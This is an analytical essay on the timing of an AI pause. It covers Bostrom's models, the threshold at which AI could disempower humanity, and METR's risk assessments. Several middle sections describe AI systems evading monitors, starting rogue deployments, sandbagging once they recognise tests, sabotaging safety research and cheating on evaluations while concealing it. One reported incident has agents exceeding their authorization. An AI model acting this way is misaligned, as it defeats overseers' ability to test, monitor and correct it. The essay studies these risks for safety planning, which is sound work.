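Nobody can launch AGI today, and safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the future into the years before AGI is technically ready for use (phase 1) and a deliberate pause between that point and large-scale deployment (phase 2). Like supporters of a late pause, he expects research to speed up once people can study the actual system and get its help, and he calls this gain a "safety windfall". After that, he expects progress to slow as researchers run out of easier problems.

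*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers eight scenarios. The table below shows one in which AGI is five years away. The last column is for a system that would carry a 50 per cent risk if developers could launch it today.

| Phase | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| 2a: very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| 2b: fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
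| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| 2d: very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling |

The best pause here lasts 1.3 years. At that point the risk is 20 per cent, and a further year of delay has to remove about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. The fast period of research then ends, and the reduction in risk falls from almost 6 points a year to 1. In the same scenario, a starting risk of 5 per cent justifies a pause of only 3.6 months, and one of 99 per cent justifies 5.7 years.

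A planner who could also speed up the work before AGI would do best to skip the five years, build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch risk would be 26 per cent rather than 20, but the benefits would arrive five years earlier. If the starting risk were 80 per cent or more, the planner would do better to keep all five years.

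The length of the best pause follows from Bostrom's assumption that the periods of rapid and fast progress last 1.3 years in total. He gives sensible reasons to expect a windfall but no measurements of its size or duration. If the period of fast progress lasted four years instead of one, his formulas would give a best pause of nearly four years and a launch risk of about 10 per cent. If there were no windfall and progress stayed at 5 per cent a year, the best pause would also be about four years, with a launch risk of 31 per cent. The case for a short pause therefore depends on the windfall, although the case for some pause after AGI arrives does not.

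The model also assumes that the windfall is equally large no matter how much safety research came before it. This makes skipping the early years look better than it probably is. Chen's research agents, for example, depended on methods published years earlier. A pause that began without that earlier work might have no rapid period.

The death rate could also change around the time AGI arrives. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause is 2.2 years. If medicine suddenly cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would lengthen to 7.4 years, or to 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would shorten to 1.3 years.

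Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall. New weapons could spread quickly, whereas medicines have to pass clinical trials and reach billions of people. But even the prospect of treatments for ageing would be a reason to wait longer, because people could then expect to live through the delay.

### Using tests to decide when to launch

The models above assume that the planner knows the risk, but in practice developers would have to estimate it from tests during the pause. Bostrom models this with a new system whose risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. The developers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20 per cent, and revise their estimate after each result. A system with a 30 per cent risk has a 30 per cent chance of failing a test.

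By the first test, the developers' average estimate has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. They should lower it to about 24 per cent if the system passes and raise it to about 64 per cent if it fails. A computer then works backwards through every combination of date and estimate to find whether launching or waiting is better. The answer is a policy, a rule for whether to launch or wait after each set of results, rather than a single best launch date.

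In the five-year scenario from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a planner without tests should pause for 1.3 years, which leaves an average risk of 20.2 per cent at launch. With tests, the average pause is 3.2 years and the average risk is 17.3 per cent. The average pause with tests is 1.1 years for a system whose true starting risk is 1 per cent, and 5.5 years for one whose true starting risk is 99 per cent.

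Tests can also shorten a pause, because without them developers would hold back safe systems for as long as dangerous ones. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, tests cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent.

These results support a conditional pause over one with a fixed end date, but testing improves the expected outcome by only 0.06 to 3.6 per cent across the eight scenarios. The benefit is small partly because the model allows very few tests. On the schedule above, the developers would run two in the first 1.3 years, a third after about 1.7 years and a fourth after six. Real developers could test much more often, although repeated tests with the same weakness would add little information.

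The tests in the model may also be more reliable than real ones, because a dangerous system fails them as often as its true risk implies. A real system might recognise a test and behave well until launch, and a series of passes would then end the pause when it was most needed. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Who gains and who loses from a delay

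A launch date chosen for the average person can be bad for many others. A person with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should prefer to launch at a risk of 20 per cent unless waiting another year would cut that risk by nearly 8 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old has so little chance of dying soon that even slow progress in reducing the risk is worth waiting for. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor have an interest in an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best delay becomes shorter.

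Bostrom answers the objection that the interests of the young matter more because a person who has reached 70 has already had a full life. He argues that old age seems less worth prolonging mainly because people associate it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

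People also care about one another. A grandparent may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, but the grandchild may want an earlier one to save the grandparent. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. His argument covers only affection between people alive now, and leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue after they die.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that the paper counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked, would turn down a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but if he is right, the models overstate the risk people would accept for themselves.

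Haggstrom also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. There seems to be good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a delay, even though a long pause also affects people who have not agreed to it. A failed launch would kill billions of people who were in no immediate danger, whereas the patients who die during a pause would die of illnesses they already have.

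### Counting future generations

If people who might be born later also count, extinction is far worse than the death of everyone now alive. Deaths during a delay do not prevent later generations from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, a very long delay could be right if it made extinction less likely.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a 2021 forum post by Binder, considers when to launch AGI. It compares background risk, which adds up year by year, with transition risk, which humanity faces once, at launch. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk.

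Let *b* be the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) the transition risk if launch happens at time *t*. Humanity's chance of surviving both is exp(−*bt*) × [1 − *p*(*t*)]. Waiting raises this chance as long as the probability of a successful launch, 1 − *p*(*t*), grows by a larger percentage each year than *b*. If *p* falls at a constant proportional rate *r*, the best time to launch is when *p* has dropped to *b*/(*b* + *r*).

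The table applies this rule with an assumed background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and compares the results with the person-affecting model at both death rates. The starting risk is again 50 per cent.

| Risk removed each year | Present people, 2.5% die a year | Present people, 0.75% die a year | Humanity's survival, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No delay | 35 years | 117 years |
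| 5% | 8.8 years | 29 years | 64 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |

The moral disagreement changes the best delay by only a few years when safety research is fast, but when research is slow, it can mean the difference between launching at once and waiting more than a century. The longest delays also depend on background risk staying at 0.1 per cent. If it rose to 1 per cent, perhaps because engineered pandemics became easier to cause, the 64-year delay at 5 per cent progress would fall to about 22 years.

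Growth could also change the background risk. Bostrom summarises a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that humanity may be rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could improve the chance of long-term survival by shortening this dangerous period, even if it made the next few years riskier. On that view, a long pause might harm future generations too.

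Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* criticised its focus on living people. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a small chance of living much longer. The simplest model does imply that a generation offered a 4 per cent chance of 1,400-year lives and a 96 per cent chance of extinction should have accepted. Nobody alive today would then have been born.

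Another commenter replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, not about maximising the number of their descendants. That may be so, but even a modest concern for humanity's future makes extinction much worse than the person-affecting models assume.

Some philosophers reject the person-affecting view. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues that, other things being equal, we have a duty to create people who would have good lives. If so, the prospect of happy future generations is another reason to prevent extinction.

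Bostrom told critics in the comments that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He studied it separately because it may be one part of a more complicated ethics. Haggstrom does not accept this defence. He thinks readers in power may treat the results as advice, and that Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

### When nobody controls the date

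All these models assume that someone can choose when to launch. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can, and that attempts to delay AI could do harm, for example by driving development into secret projects. He therefore says that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

This problem especially weakens the advice to hurry towards AGI and pause later. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, developers who rush and then pause for 1.3 years launch at a risk of 26 per cent. If the pause never happens, the risk stays at 50 per cent. If they take the full five years instead, the risk falls to 39 per cent even without a pause. A planner who doubts that the later pause will hold therefore has much less reason to hurry.

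A pause of 1.3 years is also longer than one developer could manage alone, since Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. A lead of about four months would cover the period of very rapid progress, which removes 30 per cent of the remaining risk in his model. To get the rest of the windfall, the developer would need its rivals to stop as well.

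## Pausing before or after AI systems could disempower humanity

Bostrom's models place all of the danger at launch, so in them a developer who builds AGI and then studies it for 1.3 years runs no risk during that time. A real developer would be that safe only if the system could not escape the company's control during the study. That depends on whether the system has crossed the disempowerment threshold, so the same six-month pause can improve safety by very different amounts before and after that point.

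### What the threshold measures

The disempowerment threshold is the lowest level of capability at which the AI systems in existence would have a more than negligible chance of succeeding if they tried to take control from humanity. That chance rises as the systems become more capable and falls as people's defences improve. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* uses a similar threshold: AI systems are below it while they have no option for disempowering humanity that would succeed with "non-trivial probability". He doesn't give a number for that probability. A cut-off of 1 in 1,000 puts the threshold at a lower level of capability than a cut-off of 1 in 10, so people who agree about everything else may still disagree about whether a system has crossed it.

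The threshold concerns what AI systems can do, whatever their aims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents that companies use internally, divides the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). The threshold depends on means and opportunity. Above it, the systems could take over, so people's safety depends on motive. Carlsmith calls this region the "spicy zone". The danger within it grows as systems gain more ways to take over and as fewer of them would have to cooperate to do it.

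The threshold depends partly on defences, so better computer security, monitoring that detects rogue AI activity and faster vaccine development would all raise it. A company can also push an existing system over the threshold without making it cleverer, by running more copies or giving them more access and less supervision. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher took the place of an AI model and got past a developer's monitoring with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitoring. The margin of safety in that case came from what the monitors could read, so a developer could lose it by changing how its models work.

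A developer's AI systems can become capable of disempowering humanity before it releases them. METR's assessment covered the most capable internal models at four companies, and some of the agents that matter most for loss of control may never become products.

AI systems could become able to disempower humanity before or after they reach human-level ability, although people often treat the two thresholds as the same. One guarded system with the abilities of a talented person has about as much chance of taking over the world as that person has, but a hundred thousand fast copies working together could have a much better chance. A system that is worse than people at most jobs might also be able to disempower humanity if it were exceptionally good at a few dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers or designing weapons. A superintelligence could almost certainly do so unless people's defences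 had also become superhuman. Carlsmith expects, but isn't certain, that restricting a superintelligence's options won't be enough by itself to prevent this.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) describes people who want to pause only once AI reaches human level, because they think human-level AI will help with safety research and AI will not become catastrophically dangerous until later. Dickens rejects this plan and wants a pause as soon as possible. The plan is safe only if AI has to pass human level before it could disempower humanity, and nobody has shown that it does.

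### The same six months at three points

To compare the three positions, suppose that for six months all leading developers stop training systems more capable than the current frontier but keep running their existing systems in-house for safety research.

**Well before the threshold**, a mistake costs money or does limited harm, and people stay in charge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reviews incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents went beyond what their developers had authorized during cybersecurity tests. Some of Anthropic's agents reached real computer systems and treated them as part of the exercise. These were serious failures, but the developers could examine them and change their procedures, which they might not be able to do after a failure involving a system capable of taking over.

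The weakness of an early pause is that a safety method developed on weaker systems may fail on the dangerous ones. In an interview that Reed summarised for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, says that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that he sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Six months of early research could produce a method that passes every available test and still leave it uncertain whether the method would work on superhuman systems.

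Other dangers may still favour an early pause. Carlsmith notes that AI may lower the difficulty of making biological weapons faster than defences improve, and he counts this as an argument for pausing earlier. A system could enable a small group to make such weapons long before any AI could take over by itself. A pause just below the disempowerment threshold would then come too late to prevent this.

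**Just before the threshold**, researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones and use them to do much of the research. An undetected fault could still do great damage but should not be able to end human control. However, there is little room for error, because a small gain in capability or an unnoticed weakness in the defences could put the systems above the threshold without a new training run.

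Once AI systems could disempower humanity, researchers no longer have to extrapolate from weaker models, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* explains that sufficiently capable systems may be hard to test for safety because they might deceive and manipulate the testers. If they did, good behaviour would be weak evidence of good aims.

Safety research would also depend on the systems it was meant to make safe. Carlsmith worries about "differential sabotage", in which power-seeking AI systems do honest work on capabilities but poor work on safety. Developers might see fast progress in everything they could measure and conclude that safety research was going equally well.

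The months of study are themselves risky. If systems above the threshold have a 1 per cent chance each month of taking over, the risk over six months is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent, before anyone launches anything. Continuing without a pause would carry that risk too, plus the risk from stronger systems. So a pause after the threshold is better than none, but it carries a risk that an earlier pause would avoid.

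A developer could reduce that drawback by switching off the dangerous system and working with the previous generation. The pause would then resemble one just before the threshold, except that the dangerous system would still exist as a file. Theft of that file would matter far more than theft of a weaker model, which would give the thief a useful tool but not a system able to take over. The thief could run the dangerous system without the owner's safeguards and without observing the pause.

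A pause on release alone does least at this stage, because a system able to take over could start from inside the company's network.

### A range where AI is useful but cannot take over

Carlsmith calls the range of capability just before the threshold the "sweet spot". AI systems in this range could radically improve people's ability to deal with AI risk, if developers can get them to do the work, but could not disempower humanity given the defences in place. He suggests that if restraint is limited, this range is a natural place to use it. Developers who pause earlier have less useful AI assistants to work with, while pausing later means working with systems that could take over.

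A pause within the range gives developers more time to make use of it. If the range covers nine months of progress at today's pace, but AI has tripled the pace by the time developers reach it, they will pass through it in three months without a pause. A six-month pause inside the range would give them nine months there. The same pause a year earlier would only delay their arrival, so they would still have three months in the range.

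Work done in the range can also extend it. AI systems could help programmers prove that important software has no exploitable flaws, watch for rogue AI activity and design quick tests for new diseases. Each improvement raises the capability a system would need to take over. Carlsmith's strategy is therefore to reach the range, stay there as long as possible and do a lot of AI-assisted safety work in that time. This requires investing in defences beforehand and having enough computing power for the research.

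He also points out that different kinds of work may have different ranges. AI might become useful for negotiating and checking agreements between countries before it can do much alignment research. If so, a short pause at the lower level could help governments prepare a longer one at the higher level.

The range may not exist, because AI systems may be able to take over by the time they are good enough to transform safety research. Sceptics argue that a system able to solve the alignment problem would understand its own aims well enough to ask why it should help. This objection is strongest against handing all safety research over to AI. It is weaker against using AI for limited tasks under close supervision, because people can get some useful work out of systems they don't trust. How much they can get depends on how well they can check the work, and alignment research is unusually hard to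 check.

The range may also be too short to matter. Carlsmith worries that AI may become good at capability research well before it becomes good at safety research. Developers would then speed up when they needed to slow down, and could pass through the range before getting its benefits.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* comes closest to a direct measurement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

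By that assessment, the systems of early 2026 were below the threshold, since a takeover would require far more than a small group of agents that people could shut down. AI agents were already doing useful safety research on problems with a clear score, so developers may have been near the lower end of Carlsmith's range. But the agents did poorly on open-ended research, so they were far from providing the radical improvement he has in mind. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

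The companies had some influence over the assessment. They could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, and they could remove details from the report. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the conclusion. It stands by its findings, and the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. But a government that planned to stop just before the threshold would need evidence companies could not withhold.

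### Whether anyone could stop just before

To stop just before the threshold, developers have to know how capable their systems are and how capable a system must be to take over. Their estimates of their systems' capabilities are becoming less precise, and they have never had a direct measure of the capability needed for a takeover.

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. To estimate it, METR needs both tasks that a system can do and tasks that it can't. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current set has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described this set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems could do almost all of the tasks.

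The estimates become less precise as METR runs short of tasks hard enough to test the models. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". A forum post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* criticised METR for such wide intervals and for having too few long tasks. A reply defending METR conceded the shortage but said that differences between models were generally still significant, because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks they share. The estimates can therefore still help show which model is ahead, but that doesn't help someone who has to stop below a fixed level.

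METR (2026) had even more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task does not allow. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
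| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. In its data since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days, so the uncertainty can be expressed as months of progress at that rate. The interval of 5 to 40 hours spans three doublings, or about 13 months. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 20 months, and it comes entirely from how cheating is scored. Seven months earlier, METR's interval for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 75 to 350 minutes, or just under 10 months of progress.

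METR still concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That evidence is reasonable to rely on when a model is an ordinary step forward, but it would be least reliable for a sudden jump, when a warning would matter most. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on private information, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions.

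Even if we could measure an AI system's time horizon perfectly, we would not know whether it could disempower humanity. A system that can complete month-long software projects might still be unable to overcome the security at a well-guarded company, while another might need only a few days of good work to escape from a careless one. There is no agreed way to convert task scores into a probability of takeover.

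Tests of a system's aims are also less reliable if the system behaves differently when it recognises them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found evidence that models secretly acted against their instructions less often when they recognised that they were being tested. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement after safety training came from models recognising the tests. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model that can recognise a test of its abilities might do badly on purpose, and its developer would then think the threshold was further away than it was.

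For this reason, METR was somewhat reassured by the faults it could see. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. So a clean record could mean either that a pause had succeeded or that it had come too late. To tell which, outsiders need to know how the developer trained the model, especially whether training penalised the misconduct itself or the signs of it.

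METR thinks that limited capability currently does more than good alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. This is consistent with AI systems still being below the threshold at which they could disempower humanity. It also means that the main protection weakens as each new generation of systems becomes more capable.

A developer's view of its own systems can change quickly, as OpenAI's did between GPT-5.6 and its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in self-improvement. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it named Astra its first model at that level, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

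The Critical cyber level covers only one dangerous ability, so it differs from the disempowerment threshold. A system could have that ability without being able to gather resources, survive attempts to shut it down and overcome every other human defence. Although OpenAI had defined this level in advance and had its own tests for it, it still needed 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a decision, and by then it already had the model. A developer that discovers the disempowerment threshold in the same way will already have a system that has crossed it.

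Checks at release come even later. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to cover a whole company at regular intervals, whether or not a release is due. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks developers for evidence on whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This evidence would give a better estimate of the distance to the threshold than a task score alone, but the estimate would still be a range.

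A pause agreement has to turn that range into a rule that inspectors can enforce. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 forum post, lists several options. Governments could freeze every company at its current level, let the others catch up with the leader before everyone stops, prohibit progress beyond a defined dangerous capability, or limit how many chips one organisation may hold. A limit on chips is the easiest to check but only loosely related to what a system can do. A limit on dangerous capability addresses the concern most directly, but it requires measuring capability, with all the problems that involves.

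### How early to stop

If nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, a planner has to choose whether to risk pausing too early or too late. Pausing too early gives up useful progress, including better assistants for safety research, while pausing too late exposes people to systems that could take over.

In a simple model, stopping a month too early costs 1 unit and overshooting by a month costs 9. A month here means a month's worth of ordinary progress. Let *F*(*s*) be the chance that the threshold lies at or below level *s*. If the planner allows one more month of progress from *s*, there is a chance of 1 − *F*(*s*) that the threshold is still ahead, which saves 1 unit, and a chance of *F*(*s*) that it is already behind, which costs 9 more. Progress is worthwhile as long as

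1 − *F*(*s*) > 9 × *F*(*s*)

which holds until *F*(*s*) reaches 10 per cent. So the planner should stop where there is a 10 per cent chance of having already crossed. If overshooting were 99 times as costly as stopping early, the figure would be 1 per cent.

A planner might expect the threshold to be 24 months away, with a standard deviation of 6 months, which means there is about a two in three chance that it lies between 18 and 30 months away. On a bell-shaped curve, there is a 10 per cent chance that it comes within 16.3 months. If the planner accepts a 10 per cent risk of stopping too late, a plan to stop "just before" the threshold would mean stopping almost eight months before the expected date.

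Better measurement would shorten that gap. The planner could continue for 20.2 months if the standard deviation were 3 months, but only 8.6 if it were 12. Halving the uncertainty from 12 months to 6 would let the planner continue for almost eight more months at the same 10 per cent risk. Research on measuring AI systems is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make them safer.

The planner also has to allow for the time it takes to stop. If a government needs three months to halt training after deciding to, it has to decide three months before the pause is meant to start.

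### If a single crossing is irreversible

A system that could take over might do so at the first opportunity, and then an overshoot of one day would be as bad as one of a year. In the calculation so far, a small overshoot counts as a small mistake, which would be reasonable if people could notice the error, switch the system off and go back.

To allow for this, replace the cost of 9 units a month with a single cost of *K* units for any crossing at all. Let *f*(*s*) be the chance that the threshold lies within the next month of progress. Another month now saves 1 unit if the threshold is still ahead and costs *K* if developers cross it during that month. The planner should stop when

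*f*(*s*) / [1 − *F*(*s*)] = 1/*K*

The left side is the chance that developers will cross the line next month if they have not crossed it already. The planner now looks at this chance instead of the overall chance that they have already crossed.

The table shows how many months of progress to allow when the best guess for the threshold is 24 months. In the last two columns, crossing the threshold is as bad as 10 or 100 years of unnecessary delay.

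| Standard deviation | Overshoot costs 9 times as much per month | Any crossing costs 10 years | Any crossing costs 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.2 months | 16.9 months | 14.4 months |
| 6 months | 16.3 months | 11.7 months | 6.2 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months | 3.7 months | Stop now |

With a standard deviation of 6 months, the planner who accepted a 10 per cent chance of having crossed now accepts about 2 per cent if crossing means losing 10 years, and about 0.15 per cent if it means losing 100. The advice also becomes more sensitive to uncertainty. In the last column, the same best guess can justify more than a year of further progress or none, depending only on the planner's confidence in it.

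These results depend on the small chance that the threshold is much closer than expected, which is the part of the curve people know least about. A bell-shaped curve makes that chance very small. If the planner instead thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 48 months, the 10 per cent rule allows 4.8 months of progress. But the chance of crossing in the first month is 1 in 48, so if a crossing is irreversible and worse than 48 months of delay, the planner should stop at once.

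Safety research lets the planner pause later by lowering *K*. A crossing does harm only if the systems then take over, so *K* is the harm from a takeover multiplied by the chance that one follows. Suppose a takeover is as bad as 100 years of delay and is at first certain to follow a crossing. If research reduces that chance to 10 per cent, *K* falls from 100 years to 10, and with a standard deviation of 6 months the planner can continue for 11.7 months instead of 6.2. Developers could also eventually leave Carlsmith's useful range safely in this way, by crossing the threshold only when they had enough evidence about the systems' aims to rely on those systems.

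A conditional pause can apply again at each new level of capability, so the planner doesn't have to choose a single stopping point. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, every frontier developer should stop certain work. *We're not ready* describes an ideal in which a global pause starts now, lifts only when developers can clearly make some further progress with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resumes before they go beyond that point.

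Advancing in small steps helps if each step provides new information. If developers advance by a month and find good evidence that their systems still could not take over, they can rule out that the threshold lay within that month's progress and re-estimate where it lies. But a month without trouble is not good evidence of this, because a system that had crossed the threshold could also cause no trouble while it waited for a better opportunity.

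## Whether an early pause makes a later one easier or harder

Governments can pause AI development again at each new level of capability only if one pause leaves them able to pause again. People who want to save the pause for later tend to think that using it now will leave governments less able to stop when the danger is greater. People who want to stop now tend to think that governments will get better at pausing with practice. Both views are partly right, because pausing uses up a developer's lead over its rivals but also gives officials and inspectors experience. It could also raise or lower public support for pausing.

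### The case for pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace argued in 2026 for an immediate pause, in response to people who want to wait until the last safe moment. She argues that nobody can time a pause that precisely, because stopping AI development takes a while and capability keeps rising in the meantime.

One commenter on her post listed what a pause would probably involve. Supporters would have to win over the public and policymakers, work out details such as how to track chips, and start international negotiations. The first round would fail, they would have to negotiate again, and the eventual agreement would take effect two years later. The two years are a guess, but if METR's trend since 2023 continued for that long, AI systems could complete tasks almost 50 times as long by the time the pause began.

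This is a strong reason to start the political work early but a weaker reason to pause early, since governments could negotiate now and schedule the pause for later, if they trusted themselves to choose the date.

Grace also expects a pause now to greatly increase the chance of another one. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave behind things a later pause could use, such as rules that companies had already followed and officials who had enforced them. She considers pausing the most important action in the world, and thinks the first attempt should come before the time when it matters.

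Governments could build some of that machinery without a pause, by tracking chips, training inspectors and holding trial inspections. One commenter wanted this groundwork to start now even if the right time to pause is later. But trial inspections can't show whether a company would obey an order that cost it billions of dollars. If disbelief is the main obstacle, as Grace thinks, a real pause would probably do more to remove it than any amount of preparation.

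Her argument about the public also depends on confidence. She thinks people already dislike AI but feel powerless, partly because they have often heard that nobody can stop technological progress. She expects more of them would demand action if they saw their institutions stop it. An advocate in an earlier forum debate similarly claimed that a pause becomes more popular as people get used to the idea, so there is no point in waiting for the perfect moment to ask for one. A protest organiser who commented on Grace's post credited a march with helping to prompt OpenAI's 2026 statement on a coordinated slowdown, but kept the reasons private, so outsiders can't check the claim.

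Finally, Grace disputes that the danger is still safely in the future. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous to her, nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and they are improving fast. If governments wait until they are confident of the danger, they will start a slow project very late.

Commenters disagreed about whether a "warning shot", an accident that frightened governments without ending human control, would come first and speed things up. One thought there had already been plenty of minor warnings and expected bigger ones as companies deployed AI agents across the economy. The same commenter pointed out that a hostile system smarter than people might give no warning, in which case a plan that depends on one would fail.

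### Why waiting may make a pause harder

In July 2026 Michael Dickens added to Grace's case by considering a pause once AI had reached human level. He expects money to be a much bigger obstacle by then, because human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would lobby hard against stopping. The sums were already large in June 2026, when Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed to list its shares, as Nolan reported in Fortune (*The week that changed AI*, 2026).

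Research would also be easier to hide. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more. Work that once needed a team of PhDs might need only one person in a garage with the latest model, so inspectors would have far more places to search. That person would still need a large data centre to train a frontier system, at least until algorithms improved.

Dickens does not trust the leading developer to judge when to pause. Stopping would certainly lose it money, and a rival may cause the catastrophe anyway, while continuing brings only a possibility of disaster. He expects these incentives to make the company underestimate the risk of continuing. The argument applies mainly to a company deciding for itself when to use up its lead over rivals on a pause. If the government imposed a pause on every company, the developer's own judgement would matter less,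 although its lobbyists would still argue for it.

He also thinks it is risky to plan for a world that AI has already transformed. Software that could do most people's jobs, more cheaply and in unlimited copies, would change the economy so much that a plan based on today's institutions might no longer work. A commenter on Grace's post worried that AI could flood the internet with well-written articles against a pause.

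Dickens gives the main counterargument himself. Many people already dislike AI, and they will dislike it much more if it takes their jobs. That anger could create enough political support to outweigh the money. He hopes it will, but would still try to pause now.

*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), a report on a September CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, provides some evidence for this. Worry about job losses was especially strong among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. But these people may have disliked AI for other reasons before they worried about jobs. Workers who lose their jobs could also demand compensation or limits on automation, and a government could grant both without stopping any frontier training.

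### The case for saving the pause

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause later, when it would help. If AI systems were still far from being able to disempower humanity, no such catastrophe would have happened during the pause anyway. The safety research done during it might take years to prove useful, so voters would notice the pause's drawbacks much sooner than its benefits.

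A badly designed pause would be worse. Bostrom describes regulation that slows useful products and keeps companies busy with paperwork but does nothing about the real risks. He thinks even asking for a pause can backfire. If people warn of disaster and none follows, even though nobody listened, their next warning will be easier to dismiss. AI companies may also respond to a campaign by joining forces to play down the danger. These possibilities are reasons to doubt the advice to ask at once and keep asking, though Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are.

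The comparison with money fits best when a developer or country pauses alone and so uses up its lead. One commenter told Grace that they knew of nobody who thought the whole world could agree to pause but could sustain the pause for only a few months. Grace's doubts about a fixed stock of "pausing credit" are therefore reasonable for an international pause, but they don't address the worry that pausing alone would use up a lead.

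Other opponents of an early pause fear that society will get only one chance to pause. They would save it until AI has made AI development perhaps ten times faster. In the meantime, they would draft legislation and agree on what evidence should trigger a pause. This approach might also keep the support of people who would accept a pause later but oppose one today.

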